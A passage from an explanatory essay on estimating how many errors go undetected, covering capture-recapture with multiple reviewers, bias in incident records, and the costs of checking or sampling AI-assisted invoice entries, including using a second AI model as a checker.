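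The estimate is too low when both reviewers are unable to recognise the same errors. Suppose the ledger also contains 20 misfiled pump repairs that neither Anna nor Ben can recognise. They still find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60 and 24 errors remain. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some errors are merely hard to find. With the mix of easy and hard errors that fitted Panko's groups of three, two reviewers looking for 100 errors would together find about 80 and estimate that six remained, when the true number was about 20.

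Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the capture-recapture method on software requirements with 15 to 29 known errors. Professionals at NASA reviewed the requirements. The method usually underestimated the number of errors, and no version met the researchers' standard for accuracy with fewer than four reviewers. With three reviewers, the best version's estimate was typically 27% too low.

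El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two reviewers, but they asked whether the estimate helps people decide whether to reinspect a document. In their simulations, a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers, which gives 39.8 for Anna and Ben, led to better decisions than never reinspecting. The company should therefore treat the four remaining errors as a minimum, which is still useful if four is already too many.

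### What incident records leave out

Incident records contain only errors that somebody discovered. Suppose 100 faults begin on the same day, and people find 50 of them within a month but never find the rest. Every fault in the records will have taken less than a month to discover.

Figures on detection delay and discovery channels include only errors that were found. The longest delay in Wu's study of a personal assistant was 60 days, but the assistant had been running for only about three months, so the study could not have recorded a year-long delay. If Microsoft's generative-AI services had as many undiscovered incidents as recorded ones, monitors detected about 31% of all incidents, compared with 62% of recorded ones.

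Selecting well-known failures can also make checks look worse than they are, so a collection of them is poor evidence of how often checks fail. An error that a control total catches the same evening rarely becomes an incident or a news story. Anthropic, for example, published an account of the Claude Code bug that got past six kinds of checks, but not of the bugs that those checks had stopped.

Better evidence comes from reviews that examined records whether or not anyone had complained, such as Michigan's review of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

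### What checking costs

Checking everything can cost more than the errors do. In an example from Hopkins, an AI tool saves ten minutes of drafting, and an experienced employee then spends fifteen minutes checking the draft.

Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to open an invoice and check its category, which costs £1. Checking all 2,000 would take 100 hours and cost £2,000 a day. If the clerks find 60% of the 20 errors, the company pays about £167 for each of the 12 corrections. Checking every invoice is worthwhile only if a misfiled invoice does more than £167 of damage on average, and most misfiled invoices probably do less.

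A second AI model could check every invoice for much less, but the company would have to correct for the second model's own mistakes. Let *s* be the share of correct entries that it accepts, *a* the share of wrong entries that it accepts, and *q* the share of all entries that it accepts. The true share of correct entries is then

(*q* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

If *q* is 94%, *s* is 95% and *a* is 40%, then 98.2% of the entries are correct. If *s* is 94% instead, all of them are. To measure a low error rate this way, the company has to know *s* very precisely, so people have to check a lot of entries first. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six could have needed fewer human checks than a random audit of the same precision, and no pairing could on questions with images.

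Random sampling works better when many errors have the same cause. Checking 20 random invoices a day takes a clerk an hour and costs £20. If 1% of invoices are entered wrongly and the clerk notices 60% of the errors in the sample, the clerk will find the first one after about eight working days on average. By then the ledger will have about 170 wrong entries. If the clerk traces the error to a supplier's new layout and someone fixes the cause, the company avoids about 4,800 of the 5,000 errors it would otherwise make in a year. A year of sampling costs £5,000, so it pays for itself if each avoided error would have cost the company just over £1.

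If the errors have nothing in common, finding one doesn't help to prevent or find the others. The clerk would then correct about 30 of the year's 5,000 errors for £5,000, or £167 each, the same cost per error as checking everything.

Sampling is also unsuitable where a single error can do great harm. The invoice company can check every bill above £50,000 and sample the rest. A doctors' practice that checked one AI-written summary in a hundred might learn how often the summaries are wrong, but it would leave nearly all the false diagnoses in patients' records.
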